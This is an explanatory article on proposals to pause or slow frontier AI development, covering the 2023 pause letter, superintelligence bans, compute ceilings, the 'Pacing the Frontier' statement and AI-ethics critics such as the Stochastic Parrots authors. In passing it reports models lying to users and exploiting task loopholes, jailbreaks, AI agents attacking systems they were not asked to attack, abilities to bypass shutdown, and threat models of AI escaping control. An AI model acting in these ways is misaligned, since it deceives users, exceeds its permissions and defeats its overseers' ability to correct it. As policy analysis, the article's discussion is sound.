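# Proposals to pause frontier AI development and the responses of AI-ethics researchers

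## What a moratorium on frontier AI means, and who is arguing

A moratorium on frontier AI is a suspension of some part of the work on the most capable general-purpose AI models, for a fixed period or until stated conditions hold. "Frontier" refers to the leading models at a given time and the work of building their successors. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring but is far behind it today. The idea reached a wide public in the same month as that release, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Legislators, campaigners and employees of AI companies have since made other proposals. Some of these also use the word "pause" but otherwise have little in common with the letter.

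Proposals to pause frontier AI development divide both the AI industry and its critics. Several of the best-known academic critics of AI companies rejected the 2023 letter, other critics now want a halt, and some of the companies' own leaders have spoken in favour of slowing down. Much of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people who talk about stopping "AI" often mean different stages of the business.

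### From the training run to the customer

Most frontier systems are built around a large language model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by its training task, predicting a piece of text (a character, a word or a longer string) from the text around it. The developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a very large collection of writing. The network makes a prediction, and software compares it with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more probable. This process repeats across the whole collection. BERT, which Google released in 2018, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

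The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It matters for policy because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, while there is no agreed unit for how "powerful" a model is.

The developer then trains the model further, using worked examples and graded attempts, to follow instructions, operate software tools and refuse certain requests. After testing the result, the developer decides whether to release it. It may rent out access to the model while keeping it on its own computers, or publish the parameters for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back. It may also keep the model for use by its own staff only.

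The model has to run again for every answer a customer receives. Bender and colleagues pointed out that, for widely used systems, these runs might cost far more than training in the long term. Both training and use take place in data centres, buildings that house specialised chips and the power supply and cooling they need.

The effects of a halt depend on which activity it stops. If governments stopped training, the chatbots and image generators already on sale would keep operating. If they stopped releases, companies could still build stronger models and keep them for themselves. If they stopped data-centre construction, existing centres could still train and serve models, but developers would eventually run out of room to expand.

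### Five proposals that share a name

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted to halt only the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", for at least six months. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4 and weaker systems during that time.

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built yet. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind today's models, were among those who signed a call for one in October 2025. A ban in the strict sense has no planned end. The signatories proposed lifting theirs only with broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", but they set no date, and quite possibly nobody will ever meet these conditions.

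Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause.

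A data-centre moratorium targets physical infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026. From the day it became law, the bill would bar anyone in the United States from beginning, continuing or upgrading the construction of an AI data centre. It defines an AI data centre as any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The halt would end only after Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains, and the local and environmental effects of data centres, and one of those laws would have to end it expressly.

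In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That is the sponsors' aim, but the bill itself would halt data-centre construction and affect AI development only indirectly, by making computing power scarcer. The same office counted more than 100 local communities with data-centre moratoriums, so "moratorium" can also refer to a single town's decision about its own land.

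A moratorium on state AI laws would suspend regulation of AI and leave its development alone. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee titled its press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and the lawyer Omer Tene titled his account *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene). Someone who saw only those headlines could easily conclude that senators had refused, almost unanimously, to stop AI, when they had actually refused to stop states from regulating it.

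| Proposal | What would stop | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on training | Training of models above a given level | Open letter, March 2023 |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Public statement, October 2025 |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities would improve more slowly | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
| Data-centre moratorium | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | Senate bill, March 2026 |
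| State-law moratorium | Regulation of AI by US states | Budget provision that the Senate removed, July 2025 |

### The AI-ethics researchers and the Stochastic Parrots paper

AI-ethics researchers study discrimination, labour, surveillance, environmental impact and corporate power in AI as companies build and use it today. Their best-known text on language models began in September 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, sent a private Twitter message to Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Gebru was already prominent for research showing that facial recognition made more mistakes with women and people of colour. She asked whether Bender had written anything on "ethical considerations of large language models", as quoted in KMIZ's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*. Bender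 had not, and suggested they write something together. They and five collaborators, most of them at Google, had a draft in about a month.

Bender and colleagues were worried about the size of language models, which companies had been competing to increase since 2018, and asked who benefited and who was harmed. They started with energy use. An earlier study by Emma Strubell and her collaborators had estimated that training a model with an automated search for the best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That was an extreme case; training a single BERT model took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. But the point about fairness does not depend on the larger number. They asked why people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when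 nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

They were just as critical of the training data. Internet text over-represents young people and people in rich countries, and the usual collection and filtering methods narrow the range further, so models absorb the prejudices of people who already dominate online discussion. Once a dataset is large enough, nobody can say what is in it. They called this "documentation debt" and advised developers to create only datasets they could properly document.

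*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that a language model, like a parrot, produces words without understanding them. It strings together likely sequences of words ("stochastic" means random in a way that statistics can describe). People still read meaning into fluent text, which makes the systems useful for deception and mistakes easy to miss. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports one example from the draft. In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and police arrested him. The paper assessed models from 2021 and earlier, and researchers still disagree about how much of its assessment applies to later ones.

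"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) recommended that researchers weigh the environmental and financial costs before starting, spend money on curating data, check early whether a planned system serves the people it will affect, and look for lines of research that do not depend on ever larger models. It argued against one way of building AI two years before the pause letter, but it did not ask anyone to stop or set a deadline or capability threshold.

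Google's managers objected to the paper before it was published. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that in a last-minute video meeting in late November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. On 2 December Gebru announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google would not meet them. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back.

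Dean also said that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review and had ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the draft, found 128 references and some mention of that kind of work. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. On this evidence, Dean's complaint about missing research looks weak, but his complaint about timing is harder to judge from outside. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

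According to people inside Google, Mitchell ran a script through her work email to collect notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, citing breaches of its code of conduct and the removal of confidential documents. The paper came out in March with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Later that year, Bender's (2021) slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, listed all seven collaborators, including Margaret Mitchell.

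The episode led many in the field to doubt that anyone could study AI companies critically from the inside. Bender told MIT Technology Review that many leading ethics experts worked at large technology companies because the money was there, and that the resulting incentives were perhaps not the best for science. Gebru responded by founding the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021. Skuse's essay *Slow AI*, which wrongly dates the paper to after Gebru's dismissal, describes DAIR as an interdisciplinary, community-based organisation whose researchers want AI work to go slowly enough to include people whom companies tend to overlook. According to the Wikipedia article *Timnit Gebru*, DAIR's early plans emphasised Africa and African immigration to the United States.

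The AI Now Institute is older and more closely involved with legislation. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017. Whittaker, who was working at Google at the time, left the company in 2019 after helping to organise an employee walkout. The institute is now independent of the university. Its staff publish policy research on the power of large technology companies and the effects of AI on workers and the public, and advise governments on how to limit both.

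### The AI-safety researchers

AI-safety researchers study how to keep highly capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm or escaping human control. Their central worry is that a system can score well in training and still pick up aims nobody intended, because developers adjust its parameters until the outputs look right rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but people might be unable to correct or switch off one more capable than its makers. The worst outcomes, human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, are called existential risks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned the worry into engineering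 questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the score it learns from. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. The main institutions include non-profits such as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and research teams inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many safety researchers therefore work for the companies whose products they worry about, as Gebru and Mitchell once did.

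### How far the labels hold

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the two communities by looking at who wrote with whom on 6,442 AI safety or AI ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers; for ethics researchers the figure was 68.2%. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

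In the same data, however, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. The keyword-based sorting was crude, and a safety specialist who once used a term from the ethics list would have been counted as working on both. The true share of people who know both fields well is probably lower, but the two camps still overlap.

Membership of a community also doesn't determine what someone thinks of a moratorium. Roytburg and Miller themselves cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as common ground between safety and ethics, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published against the letter within days. Those four are influential, and journalists often treat their view as the view of AI ethics, but only some AI-ethics researchers hold it. Others who share their concerns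 about labour, civil rights and the environment have come to favour a halt, usually on data centres.

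## The case for halting frontier development

Most people who want to stop frontier development because of where it might lead are AI-safety researchers or campaigners close to them. Their reasoning has changed little since 2023, but they now demand much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a draft treaty and argues that anything milder would fail. Its argument has four premises.

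### Why its supporters want a halt

The first premise is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than developers' ability to control them. Nobody can edit a trained model's parameters by hand to give it a particular aim. Scher and colleagues accept that researchers can sometimes find and activate individual features inside a network, but most of its workings remain opaque. They also point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still "jailbreak" a model by writing a prompt that gets it to produce what its developer tried to prevent, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Meanwhile, AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions in about five years. Progress could become even faster once AI systems can do AI research themselves, for which the forecasters they cite gave median dates between 2028 and 2033.

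A jailbreak is good evidence that today's training methods are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would take power from people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that developers will fail to solve this problem in time. Their point is about the burden of proof, since developers who cannot fix small failures have given little reason to trust that they will fix a large one at the first attempt.

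Nobody can say in advance which model will be dangerous. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where engineers have accident records and know the usual ways aircraft fail. Testers can check a new model for dangerous abilities that somebody has already thought of, but they will miss the others. For this reason, both Al Ramiah's group and Scher's want to stop training runs before they start, instead of testing finished models and withholding the bad ones. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another, which would take much more invasive measures.

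Another argument for a halt is that an error could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted biological attacks or wars that AI had made more likely. They treat systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity differently, because no one would be left in a position to correct the mistake. Extinction might follow because such a system acted to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of goals that did not include human survival. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, but they could not do so if the first serious accident were irreversible.

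Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, but the figures they cite measure different things. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". These two figures are personal judgements, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. The argument does not depend on the exact number, though. Scher and colleagues compare the risk with those in the nuclear industry, where regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Even if the true chance of extinction is 1%,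 most of that comparison still holds.

The last premise is that competition keeps each AI company from stopping alone, even if every company would prefer that they all stopped. A company that stopped alone would lose its place in the market, and its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a few months later. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues expect the same problem between states. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

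Some companies have promised to stop development under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists three such promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without further safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company wrote its own conditions and decides for itself whether it has met them, so the promises do little to solve the problem of competition.

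Someone who accepts only some of these premises will probably want a different policy. If good tests could identify the dangerous models, governments could license the safe ones instead of halting development. If mistakes were recoverable, it would make sense to continue and fix problems as they came up. If companies could slow down without losing out to their rivals, they could do so by themselves or with a little help from governments, which is roughly what some of their leaders now propose.

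### From a six-month pause to a call for a ban

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 asked for rather little by later standards. They included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. They wanted the six-month halt on training to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them.

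OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, which weakened the proposal because an inspector would have had nothing to compare a new system with. However, the signatories also asked governments to track large concentrations of computing power, and most later proposals build on that idea.

No leading laboratory paused. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and announced it in July. Governments did not impose a moratorium either. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies that summer, and in October it ordered developers to report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The letter therefore failed to achieve its central demand, but campaigners took up the idea of a pause. Joep Meindertsma, one of Al Ramiah's co-authors, founded PauseAI later in 2023.

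In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause or any other policy, which is surely part of why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter, were willing to sign. Supporters of a halt have since cited the statement as proof that the industry itself accepts the danger. That is fair, but the signatories agreed only that the risk deserves priority, and someone can believe this while thinking that a halt is the wrong way to reduce it.

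The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's earlier letter had proposed a six-month pause, but the new ban would last until there was both scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

The second condition, public buy-in, was the bigger change. The 2023 letter had treated the pause mainly as time for experts to catch up. Under the 2025 statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every expert thought it safe. The signatories did not specify who would measure consensus or buy-in, or how a government could tell whether a company was building superintelligence or just a better chatbot. Shortly afterwards, Scher and colleagues offered their draft treaty as an example of how such a prohibition could work in practice.

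### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Unlike his data-centre bill, this one deals with AI systems directly. Several AI companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other firms' computers. Sanders argued that it was irresponsible to let companies build stronger systems while they admitted to losing control of their existing ones.

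The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system counts if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

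The first definition is wider than the usual one. Scher and colleagues reserve the word for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and call human-level systems "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. "Match or exceed" would cover both. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does, the sponsors might be proposing to outlaw a product already on sale, depending on how regulators interpret "a broad range".

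Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further prohibition, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The deception test looks especially hard to apply, since in 2025 Scher and colleagues were already describing models that lied to their users. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

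The pause would apply to "advanced" AI development and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to bypass shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

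Sanders and Casar went further than the signatories of the 2025 statement in one respect. Their ban on superintelligence has no conditions for lifting it, so Congress would have to repeal the law to end it. They also want the United States to pursue agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not wait for other countries. Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry had objected to this.

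A few employees of the affected companies have endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and also worries about superintelligence, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

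The bill has not become law and probably will not in this Congress. It had no number yet when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and news coverage since then has not reported a hearing or a vote. Fortune considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules. President Trump, who describes AI as a race that the United States must win, attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology at the United Nations the same week the bill was unveiled. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

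### How governments could enforce a halt

A government has to find training runs before it can stop them. Supporters of a halt focus on computing power because it is the easiest part of AI development to see. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that training compute is only an indirect measure of risk, but an inspector can check it.

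Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose member countries would all ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean. Training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one: roughly two to make the prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs

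6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is 84% of the upper limit, so the developer could train the model only with approval and under supervision. Training the same model on about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion would exceed the limit and be illegal. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, from July 2023, was about the same size and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

The draft is therefore much stricter than the 2023 letter. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would allow people to keep using all these models but not to train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and a limit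 that is too high could be fatal. They call their figures best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

Intelligence agencies and police would then trace existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Any collection of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

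A rough calculation makes sense of the number 16. An H100 running at about half its rated speed performs some 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slow enough to make secret frontier training on one small cluster unattractive. But the same cluster would pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so the chip rule alone would not be enough to catch everyone who trained without the required approval.

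Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. At first, they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do much of this checking and allow more kinds of use with fewer visits.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "compute pause button", a set of controls that would together stop training runs above a ceiling. Manufacturers could build chips that cannot exceed a set number of operations, or that work only with a valid licence, which the owner could load offline. They could also restrict which other chips a chip can connect to, so that nobody could combine small clusters into a large one. A global registry would record who owns each chip, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Export controls and production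 quotas would limit how many chips reached the market.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcing a ceiling on compute to collecting tax. Legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. A ceiling on compute likewise needs a clear rule, a way to block most violations in advance, and someone to check the records. They concede that several of the mechanisms, above all the changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

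Inspections would be useless against a country that openly defied the agreement. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions, and they leave room for states to "disrupt" a project if these failed. Disruption is the most dangerous part of the plan, and they compare it to past interventions against arms-control violations.

The restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include a safety field with years of success in solving problems, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Some people at AI companies hope for a much shorter wait because AI systems may soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and any that can may already be too dangerous to rely on.

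They also address the worry that this tracking and inspection would serve authoritarian governments. They answer that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a serious point if superintelligence is near, but a reader who thinks it is remote or impossible will see real harm in the surveillance and only a speculative benefit.

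### Better algorithms and the leaking ceiling

The main technical objection to any compute ceiling is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues, who raise this objection themselves, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP of training today would take less than 10²² FLOP in a little more than four years. A developer could then reach it without seeking approval, and the treaty's unchanged limit would no longer protect against it.

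Progress can be less steady than this. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt might come with little warning. Somebody might also find a wholly different way to build AI that needs far less computing power, and counting chips would then be of little use.

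Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the ceiling as methods improve. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise it and would have the power to act fast. To decide how far to lower it, the panel would give models a broad set of capability tests. Whenever a model matched an earlier result with less compute, the panel would lower the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues believe that tests cannot be used to identify which model is dangerous, but these tests only have to show that developers now need less compute for the same performance. They still want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

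As the compute ceiling falls, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. So they propose to slow algorithmic progress too, by prohibiting research that advances general AI capabilities or helps people evade verification. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications would be exempt. Supervised training runs could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique as a sign of forbidden research.

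Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is unpopular and write that it is "normally a bad idea". Such restrictions are also much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a new algorithm may begin as a few lines of code on a laptop. They reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is less reassuring because they also expect AI systems to take over much of the research, possibly within a few years, and governments could not interview a copy of a model running on an unregistered machine.

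In 2025, Scher and colleagues could already see another weakness in their proposed agreement. OpenAI's o-series models improved their answers by using more computation when answering, which a limit on training does not restrict. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would probably still be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited.

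## The AI companies' case for slowing down without stopping

By the summer of 2026, several people who run frontier AI companies had accepted much of the reasoning behind a halt, including the point that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. But they wanted to keep building, slowly enough for safety work to catch up. They say the main change since 2023, when none of their companies paused, is that AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems.

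### AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's research institute in June 2026, describes how much development work Anthropic has handed to its Claude models. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

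Their other measurements cover work closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 the best Claude model achieved a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one achieved 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

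Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both tests, and all these figures are Anthropic's own. They are much stronger evidence that AI speeds up AI research than that AI could soon direct it.

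Favaro and Clark think the acceleration matters even if human judgement remains necessary, because most progress in AI comes from trying many small improvements. They think the trend is unlikely to stall. More probably, people will keep setting the direction while AI does most of the remaining work. AI systems may also begin to design their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Small faults in one generation of models could then grow in the next, until people lost control.

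For this reason they want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others, which is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They would also have to agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark concede that one company could pause at once without these arrangements, but they think another company would simply take the lead.

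*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, turned this into a request. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is aimed at automated development, meaning AI that does AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

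They did not specify a speed, trigger or date, and they asked nothing of their own employers. The request was modest enough for people with very different views of the danger to sign it. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

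Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that Coxon also said people building the technology privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. The resignation added no technical evidence, but public attention to the subject rose sharply.

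### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than the July statement and called for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI was helping to build it. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

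He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

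This argument is convincing about laboratory research but less so about everything else. The shared safety rules and independent audits that the 2023 letter's signatories had in mind did not require a more capable model. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the world lacks the tools to slow AI down. Governments could have started building those tools in 2023.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals. He compared the evaluators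 to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) points out that this comparison is generous, since bank supervisors get their power from the government's ability to punish banks. Karpf doubts that the industry can rein itself in, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

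Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

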